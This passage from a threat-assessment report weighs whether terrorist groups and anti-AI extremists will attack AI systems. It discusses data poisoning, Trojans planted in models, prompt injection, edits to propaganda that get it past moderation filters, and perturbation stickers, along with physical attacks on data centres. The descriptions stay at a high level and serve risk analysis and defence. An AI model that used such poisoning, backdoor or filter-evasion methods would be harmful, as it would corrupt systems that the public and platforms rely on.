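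Contributors can share only the attacks they have noticed, and noticing one may take a long time. Colter and colleagues describe how intruders exploited a weakness in Ray, the program for managing AI workloads, over seven months. Security scans didn't check for the weakness because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. That intrusion left some evidence because it used computing power that someone had to pay for, but a Trojan might leave less.

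The AI Incident Database is public and takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues collected 1,130 incidents from it, through the end of 2024. They linked 320 of these to companies in their study and found that most concerned content safety, such as harmful output, rather than technical weaknesses. This is to be expected of a database that relies heavily on outsiders, because a user can screenshot an offensive answer but can't see whether someone tampered with the training data.

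Governments may know of attacks that don't appear in any of these sources. A military that learned an enemy had fooled its drones would have good reason to classify this, since publishing it would show the enemy what worked. Police may hold back details until a trial. But governments can classify false alarms as easily as real attacks, so outsiders can conclude very little from the existence of classified files.

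### How much does silence prove?

Suppose there is a probability p that a certain kind of attack took place in some period, and a probability d that the public would have heard about it if it had. If no report appears, the probability that the attack took place becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If p = 0.10, 100 out of 1,000 such periods include an attack. If the attacks are conspicuous, with d = 0.8, the public learns of 80 and misses 20. That leaves 920 periods without a report, and 20 of them, or about 2 percent, included an attack. If the attacks are dormant, with d = 0.2, the public misses 80, so 80 of the 980 periods without a report, or about 8 percent, included an attack. The absence of a report therefore reduces the probability of a conspicuous attack by almost four-fifths, but that of a dormant attack by less than a fifth.

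The value of d is the chance that someone notices an attack multiplied by the chance that the news then becomes public. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, d is 0.2. Better detectors raise the first number and better reporting raises the second. In this example, even perfect detection would raise d only to 0.5, because half of the discoveries would stay secret.

The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence against repeated use than against a single attempt. If each of ten dormant attacks had an independent 20 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But real attacks may not be independent, since ten uses of the same undiscovered Trojan could all stay hidden for the same reason.

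The formula also shows that a lack of reports never makes a hidden attack more likely. Even if d were zero, the probability after no report would still be p. The difficulty of finding Trojans makes a lack of reports less reassuring, but it isn't evidence of hidden attacks. Anyone who thinks terrorists have already planted Trojans needs other evidence, such as a seized plan or a tampered model.

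## Will terrorist groups take up these attacks?

The argument that terrorist groups will start to attack AI has four premises: AI systems increasingly keep these groups from getting things they want, anyone can put poisoned text on the public web, AI tools reduce the skill an attacker needs, and a friendly state could teach a group the remaining skills. Each premise is partly true but faces a serious objection.

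### Motive, access, skill and sponsors

Governments and platforms use AI against terrorists, which gives terrorists a reason to want it to fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that can flag suspicious purchases and travel, follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, transcribe and translate phone calls and give them a threat score, and find posts that glorify attacks.

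Some sympathisers already seem to act on this motive. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) cites a study of 286 pro-Islamic State images made or enhanced with AI and posted on sites such as Instagram and Pinterest, which found that 22 percent, or about 63, had features specifically meant to get past automated moderation. That looks more like a habit than the disguised Facebook video did. However, the researchers inferred this purpose, and the figure doesn't show which images had to get past a trained model. It may also be too high for such images in general, because the researchers could collect only those that the platforms hadn't yet removed.

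Terrorist groups may not take up these attacks because avoiding an AI system is often easier than fooling it. A group that sends messages by courier can evade software that monitors phone calls, and its members don't need to know how the software works. Large social networks are harder to avoid because the audience is there. Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that terrorist groups have the expertise to evade the big platforms, and note that Meta says nearly 40,000 people work on its safety and security. That seems too confident, because a platform has to catch nearly every copy of a video to stop an uploader who needs only one to get through.

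Poisoning public data requires no break-in, and a small group might manage the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient, provided those documents reach the training data. In an example from Banerjee and Aarne, a developer's filter catches 99.9 percent of the poison, so the attacker has to post 1,000 times as much, or about 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne stress that this would still be only 0.00029 percent of the training data for a very large model. That percentage is worrying for the developer, but the absolute number matters more to a small group, which would have to write and post 250,000 documents to teach a model to produce gibberish.

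AI assistance could make up for terrorists' lack of skill. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and that easier access to information can overcome both. The article is about conventional violence. Its hypothetical example is an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing, for which it counts five deaths, becoming as effective as the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

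One objection is that AI will help with bombs as well as with attacks on AI. If a bomb plot takes two months and a poisoning project takes 18, and AI halves both, the bomb plot is still nine times quicker. AI would change the group's choice only if it helped much more with poisoning than with bombs. It might, because attacking a model mostly involves writing text and software, which AI agents do well, while a bomb needs materials and physical practice. Of the four premises, this one is the most likely to become stronger with time.

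A group that relies on a commercial chatbot also risks exposing itself to the company that runs the chatbot. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) quotes a user of Islamic State's main chat server who recommended models that run on one's own computer, because AI companies "may report you to the feds". Such models are usually less capable, but good enough for many tasks.

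States could pass on skills directly to terrorist groups. Byman and Subrahmanian consider Iran the most relevant case because it has capable hackers, experienced intelligence services and close relationships with armed groups across the Middle East. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a state might want a proxy because a government caught attacking American AI companies would face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

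State sponsors usually prefer actions whose intensity they can control, and a group with advanced AI skills might develop capabilities its sponsor never wanted. A Trojan is also useful only while it stays secret, so a state that had planted one would have good reason not to tell a militia. Byman and Subrahmanian report no case of a state teaching a group to attack AI systems. They expect AI-enabled support for proxies to focus on influence, cyber disruption, propaganda and targeted help.

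### What "moderately likely" means

Banerjee and Aarne offer the most explicit forecast. They rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, less likely than a state to succeed, and limited to crude methods such as poisoning public datasets. Their profiles of the three human threat actors are as follows:

| | States | Insiders | Terrorist organisations |
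|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an attempt | The most likely actor | Moderately likely | Moderately likely |
| Skill | Very high | High, with knowledge of internal systems | Moderate at best |
| Ways in | Intrusion, recruited insiders, supply chains, tricking staff | Direct access to training systems and data | Poisoning public datasets |
| Main limits | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | Prosecution, and the reach of one person's access | Small budgets, little expertise, military retaliation, prosecution |

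Banerjee and Aarne base the rating for states on earlier state sabotage of nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, and infer that states will treat AI the same way once it matters as much. They have no comparable record for terrorist organisations, so they infer that rating from what these groups want and can probably do. The only source they cite for it is a study of computer worms that use AI.

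The one method that Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups could use, posting on the public web, is also poorly suited to the two goals they attribute to such groups. The first goal is to bias a popular model in favour of the group's cause, but they consider political bias the easiest kind of tampering to find, since a tester only has to keep asking about political subjects. The second is to plant a backdoor in American military drones, but a group that can only post on the public web would struggle to reach the data used to train them. These problems make success less likely, but a group might still try, especially if it overestimated what 250 documents could do.

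Banerjee and Aarne list military retaliation and prosecution among the things that restrain terrorist groups, but neither adds much deterrence for a group whose members are already being hunted. But terrorist groups have poor access. Insiders, such as engineers at an AI company, have the access but far more to lose, so the two groups are both rated "moderately likely" for quite different reasons.

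The rating also has no numerical probability or time frame. If "moderately likely" meant a 40 percent chance over ten years, and the risk was the same every year, the chance in any one year would be about 5 percent. If it meant 40 percent within a year, developers would need to act much faster.

Banerjee and Aarne exclude criminals from their main threat actors because tampering with a model pays badly compared with theft or ransomware. They write about frontier models, so the spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter aren't a counterexample. Still, that case shows that attacks are hard to predict from motives alone, because an attacker may find a use for the method that the analyst hadn't considered.

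### How armed groups take up technology

Research on how terrorist groups adopt technology is less alarming. Byman and Subrahmanian describe most groups as conservative and short of money, time and trained people. Testing a new type of bomb gives the police more chances to notice, and if the bomb fails to explode, the group has wasted resources and embarrassed itself. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. When groups do adopt a new technology, it is usually already on sale, widely used, or proven by states and private companies. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks.

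There are also fewer groups able to run complicated projects. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports that analysts see the global jihadist movement as fractured and unable to mount an operation as sophisticated as that one today. But the same analysts warn that advanced technologies make today's threats equally dangerous.

Broekaert and Clarke divide adoption into four phases. In the first, a group's early experiments go badly. In the second, the group improves its methods while commercial products also get better. In the third, there is a breakthrough and use rises sharply. In the fourth, the authorities develop countermeasures and the group has to adapt. To get through the early phases, a group relies mostly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through repetition and can't easily write down.

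Islamic State's car bombs in Iraq and Syria are a good example of how a weapon can depend on its builders' practical experience. In the mid-2010s the group experimented with scooters, bulldozers, armoured personnel carriers and tanks as well as ordinary vehicles, and made the bombs increasingly lethal through trial and error. Towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017 their quality fell, even though the group still had the idea and presumably the designs, mainly because so many of the engineers who knew how to build them had died.

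Car bombs appealed to the group because they were fairly cheap, had results everyone could see, and became more dependable with practice. Its engineers also learned immediately whether a design had worked. The table roughly compares car bombs with attacks on AI.

| Method | Cheap? | Visible? | Dependable? | Time to learn whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb | Fairly, for a group that has explosives | Yes | Yes, after much practice | Immediate |
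| Propaganda edited to pass a filter | Yes | The propaganda is, the trick isn't | Until the platform adapts | Minutes to days |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Depends on what the AI system can do | Varies by system | Minutes, if the attacker can test the same system |
| Poster that shows cars a false sign | Yes, once someone has designed it | Yes, if traffic stops | On some cars, and less at night for a stop sign | Immediate |
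| Poisoned public data | Posting is, but not in the quantities needed | No | No | Months or more |

Of these attacks, terrorist groups are least likely to take up data poisoning, and the long wait may be the biggest obstacle. A group that posts poisoned documents today might have to wait a year for a model trained on them. If the model showed no effect, the group couldn't tell whether the developer had missed the documents, filtered them out or trained the effect away. It would learn little from the failure, so it could hardly get past the first of Broekaert and Clarke's phases. Practising on a small model at home would help with the training step, but not with getting text past a developer's filters.

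The invisibility of these attacks is a particular problem for terrorists, who need an audience. A group could announce that it had poisoned a model, but this would prompt the developer to investigate, and the group would need to reveal the trigger to prove its claim. A false claim would be much easier to make, and the developer would find it hard to disprove because nobody can yet certify that a large model is clean. Byman and Subrahmanian expect extremists to use AI-generated material to falsely claim responsibility for attacks. A claim to have corrupted a well-known chatbot wouldn't even need fake pictures, so the first report of terrorists poisoning a model could easily be based on a bluff.

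Testing an attack on a live system also risks exposing the group. If each test carries a 2 percent risk that someone notices and traces it, the chance of staying hidden through 50 tests is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Tests on a downloaded model carry almost no such risk, but they are less informative about the real target. Some published sticker attacks, for example, failed on commercial cars.

There are two good arguments against extrapolating from car bombs. First, software can store some of the skill that Islamic State lost with its engineers, so someone who has never designed an attack can run a free toolkit. Second, terrorist groups have sometimes adopted a technology quickly once they could buy it. Islamic State assembled armed drones without help from a state, and used them to drop explosives, observe the battlefield and film propaganda. An attack on AI packaged as an equally simple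 product would be much more attractive to them than anything in today's research papers.

Broekaert and Clarke see a "distinct possibility" that people inspired by Islamic State will use data poisoning or prompt injection to manipulate civilian or military AI systems, if their technical skills improve. They are more confident about AI propaganda produced by networks of automated accounts, which they call highly likely. They also note that earlier threat assessments, such as those about virtual reality, were wrong because they ignored how Islamic State actually adopts technology.

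Reasonable ratings on the British scale for the next five years differ by method. Supporters of terrorist groups will almost certainly keep editing propaganda by hand to get it past filters, some of which are trained models. There is a realistic possibility that a group or its supporters will use prompt injection against a live system, because it needs few resources, gives quick results and is already familiar to criminals. The same rating seems right for a crude attempt to poison public data, which needs only someone willing to post a lot of text. A calculated perturbation attack or a working Trojan in a widely used model is highly unlikely. Confidence in all but the first rating is low, because the history of bombs and drones may be a poor guide to attacks that consist mostly of text.

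### Hostility to AI itself

So far the motive has been practical. A group attacks an AI system because the system is in its way. But some people hate AI itself. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that the debate about how extremists might use AI has overshadowed the question of what happens when they target it.

Veilleux-Lepage describes two American cases from April 2026. On 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn it down and kill anyone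 inside. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses, and writings that warned of human extinction. Courts had not ruled on any of these allegations when Veilleux-Lepage wrote.

Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two other people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property. The suspected offence was negligent discharge, so the incident may have had nothing to do with AI.

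All these attackers used, or allegedly used, physical weapons, and so did earlier opponents of technology. None of them needed to understand how the technology worked. A French group bombed computer facilities between 1980 and 1983. In 2020, people who believed that 5G phone masts were spreading COVID-19 destroyed about 90 masts in the United Kingdom. In 2024, a German group cut the power to Tesla's factory near Berlin, which halted production and forced 12,000 workers to leave.

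Threats follow the same pattern. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation in New York, found that most violent rhetoric against data centres threatens physical attacks on the buildings, though local officials are often targets of abuse too. An earlier briefing (The Soufan Center, 2025) found calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It also mentioned that protesters burned a data centre in Kathmandu, cutting internet access across Nepal. That centre didn't run AI, and the protests were about corruption and unemployment, so the attack is evidence of how exposed such buildings are rather than of hostility to AI.

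States with many skilled programmers also use physical attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Destroying the building is a visible and fairly dependable way to stop a computer system.

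But this record is biased towards physical attacks because they are easier to notice. Opponents of AI have also used technical means when someone else had built the tools. The artists who downloaded Nightshade to protect their work were peaceful, but they were willing to corrupt a model's training. A violent movement could find such tools just as easy to use.

The people best able to attack a model for this reason already work in AI. Veilleux-Lepage found no documented case of a disillusioned AI researcher committing or planning political violence. He argues that one might still choose sabotage over leaking documents, because a leak helps only if institutions respond in time, and the researcher would believe they won't. Such a researcher would match Banerjee and Aarne's insider profile and could do more damage with access to training data than with a petrol bomb. This is still speculation,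 and as far as anyone knows, disillusioned researchers have resigned or spoken publicly instead.

It is an open question whether hostility to AI will become a lasting terrorist cause. McCabe (2026) examines this in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* by looking at how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which American police and intelligence agencies have begun to write about "anti-technology extremists". Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating ordinary opposition to AI as extremism could make violence more likely, because people turn to violence when they think they have no legitimate alternative.

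### Signs that adoption had begun

In Islamic State's case, the earliest signs would probably appear in supporters' chat rooms rather than in an official magazine. Broekaert and Clarke found that supporters usually experiment with a technology before official propaganda endorses it. Most conversations in those chat rooms are about ideas, though, and many are never tested.

Manuals would be stronger evidence if they explained how to attack AI systems. In August 2023 a pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the phrase. It suggested using chatbots for, among other things, business ideas such as modest fashion. Both publications gave fairly basic advice on using AI. A manual that explained how to make a particular platform's classifier miss an image would be a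 significant change, especially if later editions corrected mistakes in the first, because that would mean readers had tried it.

Recruitment of machine-learning specialists is harder to interpret. A group might want them to improve a drone's navigation or translate propaganda, so investigators would need to know what work the recruits were doing. A language model downloaded to a seized computer would also be weak evidence, since supporters already recommend such models for privacy. But a copy of the vision model from a common car, together with photographs of test signs taken at different distances, would be hard to explain except as preparation for a perturbation attack.

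Repeated trials would be the best evidence that a group is taking up these attacks, and AI companies and platforms are the most likely to see them. In one trial, linked accounts might upload dozens of slightly different versions of a banned picture, then post widely in whichever style got through the filter. People who re-upload a notorious video out of curiosity don't behave like that. If the same accounts started again each time the platform retrained its filter, the group would have reached the last of Broekaert and Clarke's four phases, in which each side adapts to the other.
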